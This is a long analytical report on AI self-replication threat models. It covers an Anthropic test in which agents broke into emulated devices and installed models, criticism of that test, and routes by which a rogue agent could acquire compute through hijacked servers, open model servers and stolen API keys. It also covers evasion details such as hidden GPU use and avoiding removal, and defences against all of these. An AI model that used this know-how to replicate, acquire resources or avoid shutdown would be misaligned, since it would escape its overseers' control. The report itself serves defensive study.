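Zhou and Freeman also estimated how many copies of the Gemma model a very large network of such devices could run, according to 量子位. Their example was Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, that had more than two million devices at its peak. With 15 devices running each copy, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies.

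量子位 estimates the combined output at 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 H100 accelerators. The measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second would give only about 52,000, so either the estimate assumes faster groups or one of the numbers is wrong. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, 40 H100s cost $100 to $160 per hour, so an attacker who had taken over two million household devices would have about as much computing power for running models as a small company could rent. The difference between the two output figures hardly affects this comparison.

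Cheap devices are therefore a very poor source of computing power. They would still appeal to an agent because few owners check what their television is doing. Their combined output is also enough for many attacks. At 52,000 tokens per second, the whole network could make about 45,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each per day, although each attempt would take three days.

### A small board that already has a job

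The TV boxes in Anthropic's laboratory had no other tasks to run, but a device in someone's home usually does. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test on such a device, a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that controls part of his house.

He ran a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits. Its file took up 768 MB, and memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. The board kept controlling the house while the model ran. The model read about 37 tokens per second and wrote about 13, which was 33 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes wrote. It could write 100,000 tokens in a little over two hours.

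The model was much less impressive at following instructions. Saxton scored its answers to six prompts on eight points, and it got six of them right. It kept to three rules about wording and worked out that "about a third" brightness meant 33 percent, but it added formatting that he had told it to leave out. He also told it to refuse requests for any device not on a list of three, but it still produced a command for a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This did no harm because the commands weren't connected to anything. An agent that breaks into computers has to keep track of many more details than a list of three devices.

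Saxton also had the 4-billion-parameter version ready, and he thinks it would probably have refused the garage request. His software estimated that it needed 3.6 GB of memory and did not start it, because the board had only 3 GB to spare. An agent is therefore limited by the memory a device has free, which is less than the total on the packaging. An attacker would not care about leaving memory for the lights, but an agent that takes all of it makes its own removal more likely, because an owner whose lights stop working will restart the board or replace it.

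Saxton concludes that the hard part is now controlling what a model may do, and no longer computing power. His result only partly supports this. The board easily ran a model that made basic mistakes, but it lacked the memory for the model he expected to do better. The test covered one board on one evening, so it is a rough guide to what such devices can do.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

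A device with enough memory still needs software that can run a model on its particular processor and operating system. Setting up this software often means dealing with missing components and obscure errors, and the errors vary by device. 爱范儿 considers this the most underrated step in replication, and Palisade's agents often failed at it, even on servers with the right accelerator.

In Anthropic's set-up test, Qwen3.5-9B had to get an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, running on nine types of hardware. The devices ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small hobbyist board, to a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Qwen succeeded on eight. The two models are nearly the same size, so a device that can run Llama could probably also run the Qwen model that installed it.

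This result matters for compatibility, which limited every worm from Morris to WannaCry. An agent that can adapt its software on arrival doesn't need the separate builds for each type of processor that Mirai needed, so its susceptible population N is larger. It still can't install a model on a device with too little memory.

The figure of eight out of nine is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works. In repeated trials on unfamiliar devices, the first generation of Qwen agents succeeded only 45% of the time. When an agent got stuck, the researchers' software started a new one and gave it the previous agents' notes on what they had tried. Each fresh start counted as a new generation, which was not necessarily a copy that had moved to another machine. The trials ran for six generations, and the later ones succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, according to 量子位.

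Raising the success rate from 45% to 84% reduces the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to 1.2. If each attempt takes three days, the agent saves about three days per device. The improvement is also easy to pass on, because the notes are text and nobody has to retrain the model. Conventional worms didn't improve this way. The corrected version of Code Red, for example, did not improve the copies already in circulation.

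Zhou and Freeman also let the 9-billion-parameter model query a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. According to 量子位, this didn't help because the small model could not formulate the right questions when it ran into a complicated fault. If that holds more generally, an agent on a cheap device would gain little from occasional access to a better model elsewhere. Guan and colleagues' design avoids the problem because the larger model makes all the decisions and the weak device only carries them out.

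### Spreading across eight emulated devices

In the third test, an agent had to do all the steps in sequence. The researchers put eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall and started the agent's attack from one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, break into them, install a working model on each and continue from there.

With GLM-5.2 controlling the process, all eight devices ended up with a working model in four of five trials, and seven did in the other. That success rate, 39 out of 40, is far higher than Palisade's agents achieved with any model. But the devices had an open port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in, and it only had to move an 8-billion-parameter model.

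林 reports that the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, did not get a working model onto a single device. Qwen3.5-9B had managed the set-up step on eight types of hardware, so it must have failed here because of the other steps or their number. Small error rates add up quickly in a long task. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, completes all 20 in 12% of its attempts.

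The Gemma model that ran on the TV boxes is the same one that failed to carry out the attack. The spread test used a model that could not run on those devices. 爱范儿 describes this as a race between the largest model that fits on such devices and the smallest model that can replicate, which is still too big for them.

### Why GLM-5.2 did not copy itself

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 93 of the TV boxes. GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices instead. The test software checked that each new Llama was answering requests, then launched the next agent, which also relied on GLM-5.2 on the server.

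Nothing in this test set up a working copy of itself, so nothing replicated. The Llama models played no part in the attack, and they almost certainly could not have continued it, because three newer models of that size failed. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread at once and left a few devices with an idle language model on them.

Claude Opus also installed a weaker model in Palisade's runs, but that model could continue the attack by itself. Anthropic's test is closer to the main runs of Guan and colleagues, where the copies also depended on a model running elsewhere.

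The spread test also did not show that GLM-5.2 could put a model on a device as limited as the ones in the hardware test. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 GB at 4 bits, which is all the memory a TV box has. The emulated devices must have had more memory than the real boxes, or else the agent used weights quantised to fewer than 4 bits.

### How hard would such an agent be to stop?

The server was a central off switch, which Zhou and Freeman expect a future agent to lack. If small models became good enough to do the whole job, people would have to clean up the devices one by one, and most would belong to households without security staff.

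林 lists some of the defences that Zhou and Freeman propose: watching for transfers of model files, for devices that unexpectedly send data to each other and for scanning, then isolating the infected devices and telling their owners. Internet providers could do much of this work. A TV box downloads gigabytes of video every evening, so large uploads are probably the best sign of infection.

林 describes a study of 220 internet provider customers infected with Mirai, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2019. The provider isolated some customers by restricting their connections to little more than instructions for removing the infection, which got rid of 92% of their infections within 14 days. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who received no notice.

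If infections disappear at a steady rate, a 92% drop in 14 days means a removal rate g of about 0.18 per day. An agent that doubles every three days has a spread rate b of about 0.23 per day. Isolation on this scale would lengthen its doubling time to about two weeks but not quite stop it. If the agent would otherwise double every four days or more slowly, the number of infected devices would shrink.

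This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every provider in every affected country isolates every infected customer as soon as the infection starts. Providers would first have to find out who is infected. Mirai was also easy to remove, since it stayed in a device's working memory and disappeared when the owner restarted the device. An agent that had saved its weights to the device's storage could survive a restart. But the calculation suggests that slow spread would be a serious weakness for such an agent, even without a central off switch, if governments or providers had prepared for it.

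### The criticism of the study

The sharpest critic was Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Nolan quotes three of his reasons: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the researchers deliberately left the devices open. According to The Dispute Index, he also wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

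He is right that the tests showed no self-replication, because GLM-5.2 stayed on its server. He is also right about hacking, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise notes that the researchers had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman don't dispute this. They call the result an upper bound on what an agent would achieve in the real world, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

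The open port is less artificial than Kurtzer's criticism suggests. 林 cites an analysis of Kimwolf by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that some Android TV boxes leave the factory with the same kind of access open and that criminals have used it. The test therefore represents the worst-secured devices on the market fairly well, although an agent would still have to reach those boxes inside people's homes. It represents other devices poorly, because an agent would need a real exploit to get into boxes whose makers have closed the port.

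The objection about agency matters less if a criminal releases the agent, because the criminal would also tell it to spread. The test software's role is a more serious problem. A real agent would have to check its own work and start the next copy itself, and Palisade's agents rarely managed to do this.

The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

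Much of the disagreement is about which claim the experiments were meant to support. Kurtzer disputes the claim that AI models can already spread like worms without a data centre, and the tests clearly don't establish that. The eight emulated devices were themselves cloud machines. Zhou and Freeman claim that small models "may be months away" from being capable enough, based on a forecast that such models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. If the forecast is right, the agent would no longer need the separate server. Each copy would still need a group of TV boxes, unless a model small enough to run on one box became equally capable.

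## How much ability fits in a small model

Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models will soon match GLM-5.2 assumes that models can keep getting better without getting bigger. They have done so before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in June 2023. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion, slightly beat it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on LMArena, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. At 4 bits per parameter, GPT-4's weights would take up 900 GB and Gemma 2's would take up 13.5 GB.

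Developers get more ability into a small model by training it on a larger model's outputs, storing its parameters in fewer bits, giving it better training data, and pairing it with software that makes up for gaps in its knowledge. Each method has limits that matter for an agent.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). A developer collects questions and tasks, and the teacher writes an answer to each, usually including its reasoning. The developer throws out answers that fail a check, such as a maths solution with the wrong result. The student then goes through the remaining answers one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average of

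loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.51. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also show the student what probability the teacher gave to every other token, which teaches it more per example.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with Qwen2.5 32B, using its own much larger model R1 as the teacher. Epoch AI lists the smaller model's scores from before and after. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and the Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks.

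| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 47 | 70 | 26 |
| The same model after distillation from R1 (January 2025) | 62 | 74 | 41 |
| An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after distillation from a newer R1 (May 2025) | 61 | 74 | 42 |

The 32-billion-parameter model improved a lot without its weights file growing. Four months later, a model a quarter of that size had almost the same scores.

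The gain on MMLU-Pro was much smaller than on GPQA, probably because distillation transfers reasoning methods better than facts. A small model has less room to store facts. In an extreme case, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, matched the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (61 to 60) but scored 25 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Such a lack of knowledge would hinder an agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar devices.

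Distilled models like these also reach their scores by writing out long chains of reasoning, which takes time on a slow machine. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each decision would need nearly an hour and a half per decision on Anthropic's 15 TV boxes. The cheapest devices therefore can't make practical use of some of the ability that distillation adds, even when the weights fit.

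Distilling a model takes accelerators, but once someone has done it, anyone can download the result. An agent might also try to train a smaller successor itself. On PostTrainBench, a test of how well an agent can train small models, GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.2, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？”，马斯克“可能明年Q1”，智谱CEO唐杰“不需要那么久* (2026). But an agent with the hardware to train a smaller model would have less need for one.

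### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a limited set of values. Suppose a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7. With 4 bits, the 16 possible values are 0.1 apart, so rounding changes a parameter by at most 0.05. With 8 bits, there are 256 values and the largest error is about 0.003. With 2 bits, there are only four values and the error can reach 0.25, which is more than the size of many of the parameters. This is why models usually lose very little ability at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4, then get worse quickly below that.

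A small loss on a benchmark can become a large one over a long task. Suppose that quantisation lowers a model's success rate on a test of single steps from 98% to 97%. On a task of 50 such steps with no chance to recover from mistakes, its success rate falls from 36% to 22%.

Guan and colleagues' agent spread to 20 machines with a quantised model, so quantisation doesn't necessarily stop an agent from spreading. How much quantisation reduces an agent's ability is less clear, because Saxton tested only one model at one level of quantisation. The mistakes on his board could have come from quantisation or from the model having only 1 billion parameters.

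Quantisation is also a one-time saving. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits per parameter shrinks a model by a factor of four, and doing the same again would leave only 1 bit per parameter. Any further progress has to come mostly from better training.

### Better data and outside help

Microsoft's Phi models are a good example of how training data can improve a model without making it much larger. Phi-3 Medium and Phi-4 came out eight months apart in 2024, and both have 14 to 15 billion parameters. Phi-3 Medium scored 33 on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, and Phi-4 scored 57.5. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text that larger models had written to teach particular skills, so the method overlaps with distillation.

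The improvement was uneven. Phi-4 beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by more than 8 points on GPQA Diamond but trailed it by 85 points on LMArena, so people would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 62% of the time. Better training data mainly improve a model on the tasks they cover. Few developers write training examples about installing software on an obscure television box, although training on ordinary programming probably helps with that too.

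A harness can supply some of what the model lacks. It can hold manuals, published advisories or notes from earlier attempts, like the ones that helped in Anthropic's set-up test. It can also catch predictable mistakes. Saxton's small model made two kinds of error, and he points out that ordinary software could have dealt with both by removing unwanted formatting and checking each command against the list of real devices.

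But an author can write a check only for a mistake they foresee. The more decisions an author moves from the model into ordinary code, the more the agent resembles a conventional worm, which can do only what its author planned. Reading also takes time, and Saxton's board would need nine minutes to read a 20,000-token manual.

### How far small models trail the largest

Epoch AI measured the lag between when any model first reached a given score and when a model small enough to run on a single gaming GPU did. Across four measures, the lag was 6 to 12 months. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75.

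Those data end in August 2025 and cover models that fit on a graphics card costing up to $2,500, which is far more powerful than a TV box. A 32-billion-parameter model must be quantised to fit on such a card, so scores from the full-precision version would be a little too high.

Other studies compare the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

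| Measured by | Which models | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to August 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming GPU | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight, any size | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight, any size | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Open-weight, any size | 4 to 6 months |
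| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Open-weight, any size | 8 to 10 months |

Only the first row covers models that an agent could run on common hardware. The best open-weight models are usually very large. GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind, but it needs ten data-centre accelerators at 8 bits, so its short lag is weak evidence of what a household device will be able to run.

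All of these lags measure the age of the closed models that open models have now matched. Open models may take a different amount of time to match today's best closed models. The true lag is also probably longer than these figures, because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, as Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes.

### Why a benchmark score can mislead

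The difference between public and private benchmarks in the table is nearly a factor of two. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that developers of open models let test questions slip into their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. It also speculates that the lag on real work is longer still. Other biases could make the lag look longer than it is. Researchers often test open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform slightly worse, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for specific benchmarks.

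Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that shorter ones don't. On the programming benchmark FrontierSWE, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1. On the harder SWE-Marathon, GLM-5.2 scored 13, half of Opus's 26, as 华尔街见闻 reports.

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures this more directly, by how long a task takes a skilled person and how often a model completes it. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives METR's November 2025 figures for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model. It completed half of the tasks that take a person 58 minutes and 80% of those that take 15 minutes. This matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months old at the time.

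Progress in open models may still be real. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Those are large models, though. The best test of small models would be to have them do the whole job. Clark suggests using Guan and colleagues' experiment this way, since its success rate leaves room to measure improvement in later open-weight models.

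### Cheaper does not always mean smaller

The price per token for a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI, though the size of the drop varied by task.

The price of using a model of a given ability can fall faster than the model's size, because prices also fall when chips improve, when one accelerator serves many users at once, and when companies compete. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the computation per token but not the memory needed. An agent that has to fit into 4 GB gains nothing from a 700 GB model, even if that model is cheap to run in a data centre.

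The decline in computation needed for the same work matters more for the other designs. If a captured GPU can do the same work with a tenth of the computation, it can serve about ten times as many copies of an agent that share one model, as long as memory doesn't run out first. An agent that uses a stolen account could do more before the bill attracts attention.

### Will a small model match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026?

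Zhou and Freeman measured how fast small open-weight models had improved and, by extending that trend, estimated that they would reach GLM-5.2's level around the end of 2026. They say small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Dispute Index notes that they call the date a rough estimate and that it holds only if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

Anthropic's date fits the other measurements. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched a closed model from early March. If models that fit on a gaming GPU trail closed models by 6 to 12 months, they should reach that level between September 2026 and March 2027. Anthropic's date is in the middle of this range, but it has the same problems as the benchmarks it relies on. If the real lag is twice as long, as the private tests suggest for open models in general, the range becomes March 2027 to March 2028.

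Using GLM-5.2 as the target adds uncertainty in both directions. It was the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's spread test, and the models that failed were much smaller. A somewhat weaker model might also have passed, in which case small models could reach the required ability sooner. But matching GLM-5.2 would show only that a small model could spread among devices as open as those in the test.

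As of early December 2026, the forecast still had a few weeks left. A model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completing the spread test by itself would be much better evidence than a small model scoring high on a programming benchmark, which wouldn't settle the forecast because small models already do well on individual steps.

Even then, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for one TV box. In 2025, about four months passed before an 8-billion-parameter model matched the scores of a distilled 32-billion-parameter one. If that happened again, a model a quarter of the size might match the 30-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2027. At 4 bits, its weights would still fill a TV box's whole memory, so an agent would need an even smaller model or a better device.

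### Neglected devices and defended networks

People who agree about these trends can still disagree about the danger, because they have different targets in mind.

Some devices take a fixed amount of skill to break into, no matter how much better the best models are. A TV box that shipped with an open port and will never get an update is no harder to attack in 2028 than in 2026. A lag of 6 to 12 months therefore only delays the problem. Within a year or two, a model that fits on common hardware will probably be able to do whatever GLM-5.2 can do to such a device today. Similarly, a commenter on *How far behind are open models?* who uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B says the smaller model is good enough for some programming work, however far ahead the frontier is.

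A company's security team can use the best available models to find and patch flaws and watch for intruders, so the ability an attacker needs rises as those models improve. If small models stay 6 to 12 months behind, an agent that runs on one will always face defenders with better tools. But this lead only helps defenders who use it. Suppose the best models can find a certain flaw nine months before a small model can. A company that takes a year to patch it will be exposed to the small model for three months. Having a fix available isn't enough either, since WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

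*The Next Ecology* predicts that major corporations will cope better with self-replicating AI because they can pay for frontier models and large teams of security programmers, and it expresses more concern about small projects. Households are in a worse position than either, since most have nobody responsible for finding security flaws in devices such as televisions.

Agents would face competition even for neglected devices, because criminals want the same TV boxes and routers. Mirai, for example, removed rival malware from the devices it infected. An agent with a small model might break into a box easily and then lose it to a criminal who uses a better model, since a device that is easy to break into is easy for others to take too.

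The case that model size will remain a limit is therefore much stronger for defended networks than for neglected devices. On a defended network, an agent needs a model close to the frontier, and such models have stayed far too large to run on ordinary hosts. The ability needed on neglected devices is fixed and small models are approaching it, so slow inference and limited memory will probably hold an agent back for longer than lack of skill.

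## How much computing power can be stolen and kept

An agent that runs badly on a television box could run on a hijacked GPU server, or send its requests to a commercial model through a stolen account. Criminals already steal both kinds of computing power. Unlike the agents in laboratories, these criminals have to find targets on the real internet and keep their access while owners and security companies try to remove them.

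### Hijacked servers

Many criminals who take over a server use it to mine cryptocurrency, running calculations that earn digital coins. The server's owner pays for the electricity, so even small earnings are profit.

A cryptomining operation that began in April 2026 infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Markovic's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). Most of the victims ran open-source AI software, such as Ollama, which runs models on the user's own machine, or LiteLLM, which passes requests to various model providers. The attacker also used infected servers to search for new victims. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs found the operation in early June, about seven weeks after it started, while investigating a flaw in a different product. Its scanning, rather than its mining, exposed it when one victim contacted an unfamiliar server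 and then began scanning for other devices.

Another campaign targeted clusters of machines that run Ray, open-source software for dividing AI work among many computers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, report that the campaign may have started in September 2024, 14 months before their company, Oligo Security, identified it in November 2025. They don't say how many clusters the attackers took over, but one had a terabyte of memory and others had A100 accelerators.

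The owners were unlikely to notice from Ray's own dashboard, which showed GPUs as idle while a hidden miner was using 23.9 GB of their memory. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, with a cache for 100,000 tokens, would need less, at 16.8 GB. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which miners on a Ray cluster hid their GPU use with a modified Nvidia library. Defenders therefore need a measurement that an intruder on the machine can't alter, such as the power the server draws.

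Removing the malware from the sites that hosted it did little to stop the attackers. GitLab, a code-sharing site, removed their account on 5 November 2025, but by 10 November they had moved to GitHub, another code-sharing site. When GitHub removed their files a week later, they uploaded new ones the same day.

However, an AI agent could not steal as much usable computing power as mining campaigns do. A miner needs little memory and can do useful work on almost any processor, and some of the Ray attackers' software looked for machines with at least four processors, later eight, rather than for a GPU. Most such machines could not run an agent's model at a useful speed. The agent would also have competition, since several criminal groups were fighting over the same clusters and shutting down each other's miners.

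### Model servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but a user can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, which lets strangers use the model without breaking in.

Counts of these open servers range from about a thousand to 175,000, largely because people count them differently. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts every host seen during 293 days of scanning. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a blog post, compares single searches of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counts the servers that replied to a test prompt.

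| Source | What it counts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | One search, September 2025 | 1,139 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | The same search, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Censys | Public servers | 10,600 |
| Censys | Those that answered a test prompt | 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | All hosts over 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Hosts that appeared in more than 100 observations | About 23,000 |
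| SentinelLABS | Hosts that were steadily online and could call other software | 5,000 |

The largest figure is the least useful to an agent because more than a third of those hosts appeared only once, and home internet addresses change, so one PC may be counted several times. The count of 23,000 persistent hosts is close to the April 2026 search result. Some of the rise since September 2025 comes from better indexing by Shodan, but according to the blog, this probably doesn't explain a 22-fold increase.

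Most of these servers run small models. The most common size is 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the servers, and smaller sizes are nearly as common. Models of about that size failed Anthropic's spread test, so an agent could use many of these servers for simple tasks but few of them to direct a break-in.

Attackers are certainly looking for such servers. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that decoy servers run by the company GreyNoise recorded over 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 such sessions on their own decoys in December and January, and linked them to a business that resold access to AI models. These figures measure interest rather than success, because one attacker can produce thousands of sessions and decoys are built to be easy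 to get into.

### Stealing access instead of a machine

Software usually accesses a commercial model with an API key, a secret code the provider uses to determine which account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model.

In March 2026, someone stole a key from METR (METR, 2026). A researcher had put an app on a rented server, and a fault in the app switched off its login check without warning. The server was open to the internet for several days. The thief used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for publicly available models.

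METR's staff didn't notice for so long because they often run large evaluations and are used to strange error messages. The credits were free, so no bill alerted anyone, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Staff eventually realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation. They traced it to the server, shut the server down and replaced the credentials on it. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

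Spending $600,000 in three weeks comes to about $1,190 per hour. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, this would pay for roughly 300 to 480 H100 accelerators running day and night. Two million hijacked TV boxes are equivalent to about 40. The figure for the stolen key overstates the hardware equivalent, because the price of a commercial model covers more than hardware. Still, a single badly protected key can be worth more to an agent than a huge number of household devices.

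Smaller customers notice theft sooner because it stands out against their normal spending. KPMG cites a stolen key for Google's Gemini that led to charges of over $82,000 in 48 hours on an account that normally spent $180 a month. The METR thief spent less per day and hid, perhaps unintentionally, among an organisation's ordinary heavy use. An agent would do best with keys from large AI users, or with many keys that it used lightly.

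Thieves also sell the access they steal. Smith reports in *AI Token Jacking* that Unit 42 found stolen keys reach resale services within minutes. In one case, the unauthorised use cost nearly $1 million before the victim stopped it. An agent with some money could therefore buy stolen access instead of stealing it, but a key shared by many buyers will attract attention sooner.

### Who can cut the agent off

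An agent that hijacks a GPU server has to copy its weights onto the machine, which isn't necessary with a stolen key. Open model servers already have weights on them, but for whatever model the owner chose.

| | Hijacked GPU server | Open model server | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent need to move weights? | Yes | No | No |
| Which models can it use? | Open-weight models that fit | Those the owner installed | The provider's, including closed models |
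| Who can stop it? | The owner or hosting company | The owner or hosting company | The provider or account holder |
| What does one shutdown remove? | One host and any copies that rely on it | One source of model access | Every copy that uses the account |

The agent is vulnerable because the provider can close its account. The provider sees all the requests, can compare accounts, and may be able to close hundreds of them at once. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that some providers already detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. Nobody can see activity across open model servers in the same way. SentinelLABS found about a third of these servers on home and telecom networks, where security teams often have no authority to switch them off.

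How long an agent could rely on stolen accounts depends on how fast it steals new ones. In the steady state,

working keys = new keys per day × average number of days before somebody cancels a key

A campaign from late 2026 gives an idea of how much computing power can be stolen. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes how attackers used AI to steal more than 50,000 credentials, including keys for AI platforms, from over 19,000 victims. According to Fadilpašić's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (2026), this took ten days, and the victims paid for most of it. The attackers thus used stolen resources to steal more, which a self-replicating agent would also have to do.

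The campaign collected about 5,000 credentials a day. Suppose that 1% of them, or 50 a day, were working keys for capable models. If each lasted two days, as in the Gemini case, the attackers would have about 100 working keys at any time. If each lasted three weeks, as METR's did, they would have about 1,050. Cancelling keys after two days instead of three weeks would therefore cut the agent's supply about tenfold, even if just as many were stolen. The 1% is a guess, and two well-publicised cases are a poor guide to how long most keys last.

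Defenders can cancel keys even before a thief uses them. Cisco Talos found data stolen from 766 hosts and told the service providers, so that the providers could quarantine the credentials (*UAT-10608*).

### Malware that calls a model

According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, some criminals use malware that calls a commercial language model while running on an infected machine, so it can adapt to what it finds there.

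This kind of malware can be almost as small as a conventional worm because the model stays on a server. It avoids the hardware limit as the weaker hosts did in Guan and colleagues' experiment. But if every copy uses the same key, investigators who find one copy can disable them all by getting the key cancelled.

Commercial providers close accounts linked to malicious activity, and payments leave a trail, so according to Intezer, attackers look for access that can't be traced to them. They buy it anonymously, use free services, search for leaked keys, or send requests to model servers that their owners have left open. With an open server, no provider can cut off the malware, but the model is usually weaker.

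Malware that consults a model shows that criminals can already build model access into working malware, which is one of the parts a self-replicating agent would need. But such malware may only write commands for one infected machine and never try to reach another.

### How many suitable machines could an agent reach?

There is no direct count of the machines that an agent could both take over and run its model on, but we can estimate the number roughly. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 16.8 GB of memory with its cache, slightly too much for a 16 GB GPU, so we assume that a suitable host has a GPU with at least 24 GB.

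**Data-centre machines.** Guan and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 20 million Nvidia GPUs is equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 million servers with eight GPUs each. Chips from other companies would raise the total, though many of those chips are in the data centres of a few large firms with good security.

**Consumer machines.** Nobody publishes a reliable count of PCs with at least 24 GB of graphics memory. Cards with that much memory are expensive, and most gamers have less, so 5 to 20 million is a plausible guess.

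This gives about 7 to 22 million suitable hosts worldwide, but only a small share are open to attack from the internet. Internet scans are a starting point for counting these, though many of the servers they find have no suitable GPU. Markovic's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) gives a lower count, reporting hundreds of exposed GPU servers with a flaw in their monitoring software.

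| Exposed servers | Number found | Assumed share with a suitable GPU | Suitable hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with the flawed GPU monitoring software | Hundreds, say 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Persistent open Ollama servers | 23,000 | 10% to 30% | 2,300 to 6,900 |
| Exposed Ray servers | 230,000 | 2% to 20% | 4,600 to 46,000 |
| Total | | | About 7,000 to 53,000 |

The total is less than 1% of all suitable hosts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Ray servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz say some of the 230,000 are decoys, and nobody has published what share have GPUs. They also describe the growth inconsistently, as a rise from "a few thousand" in one place and as a tenfold increase in another, which makes the trend less certain.

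Not all exposed machines are vulnerable. A stranger can use the model on an open Ollama server but needs a further flaw to install anything, so the total may be too high. It also double-counts any server that runs more than one of these programs.

The estimate may also be far too low, because scans miss machines behind a company's firewall or a home router. An intruder can reach those through a stolen password or from another infected machine, as WannaCry did once inside a network. Home PCs matter most. If an attacker could take over 1% of the 5 to 20 million PCs with large graphics cards, that would add 50,000 to 200,000 hosts, though a share of 0.1% would add only 5,000 to 20,000.

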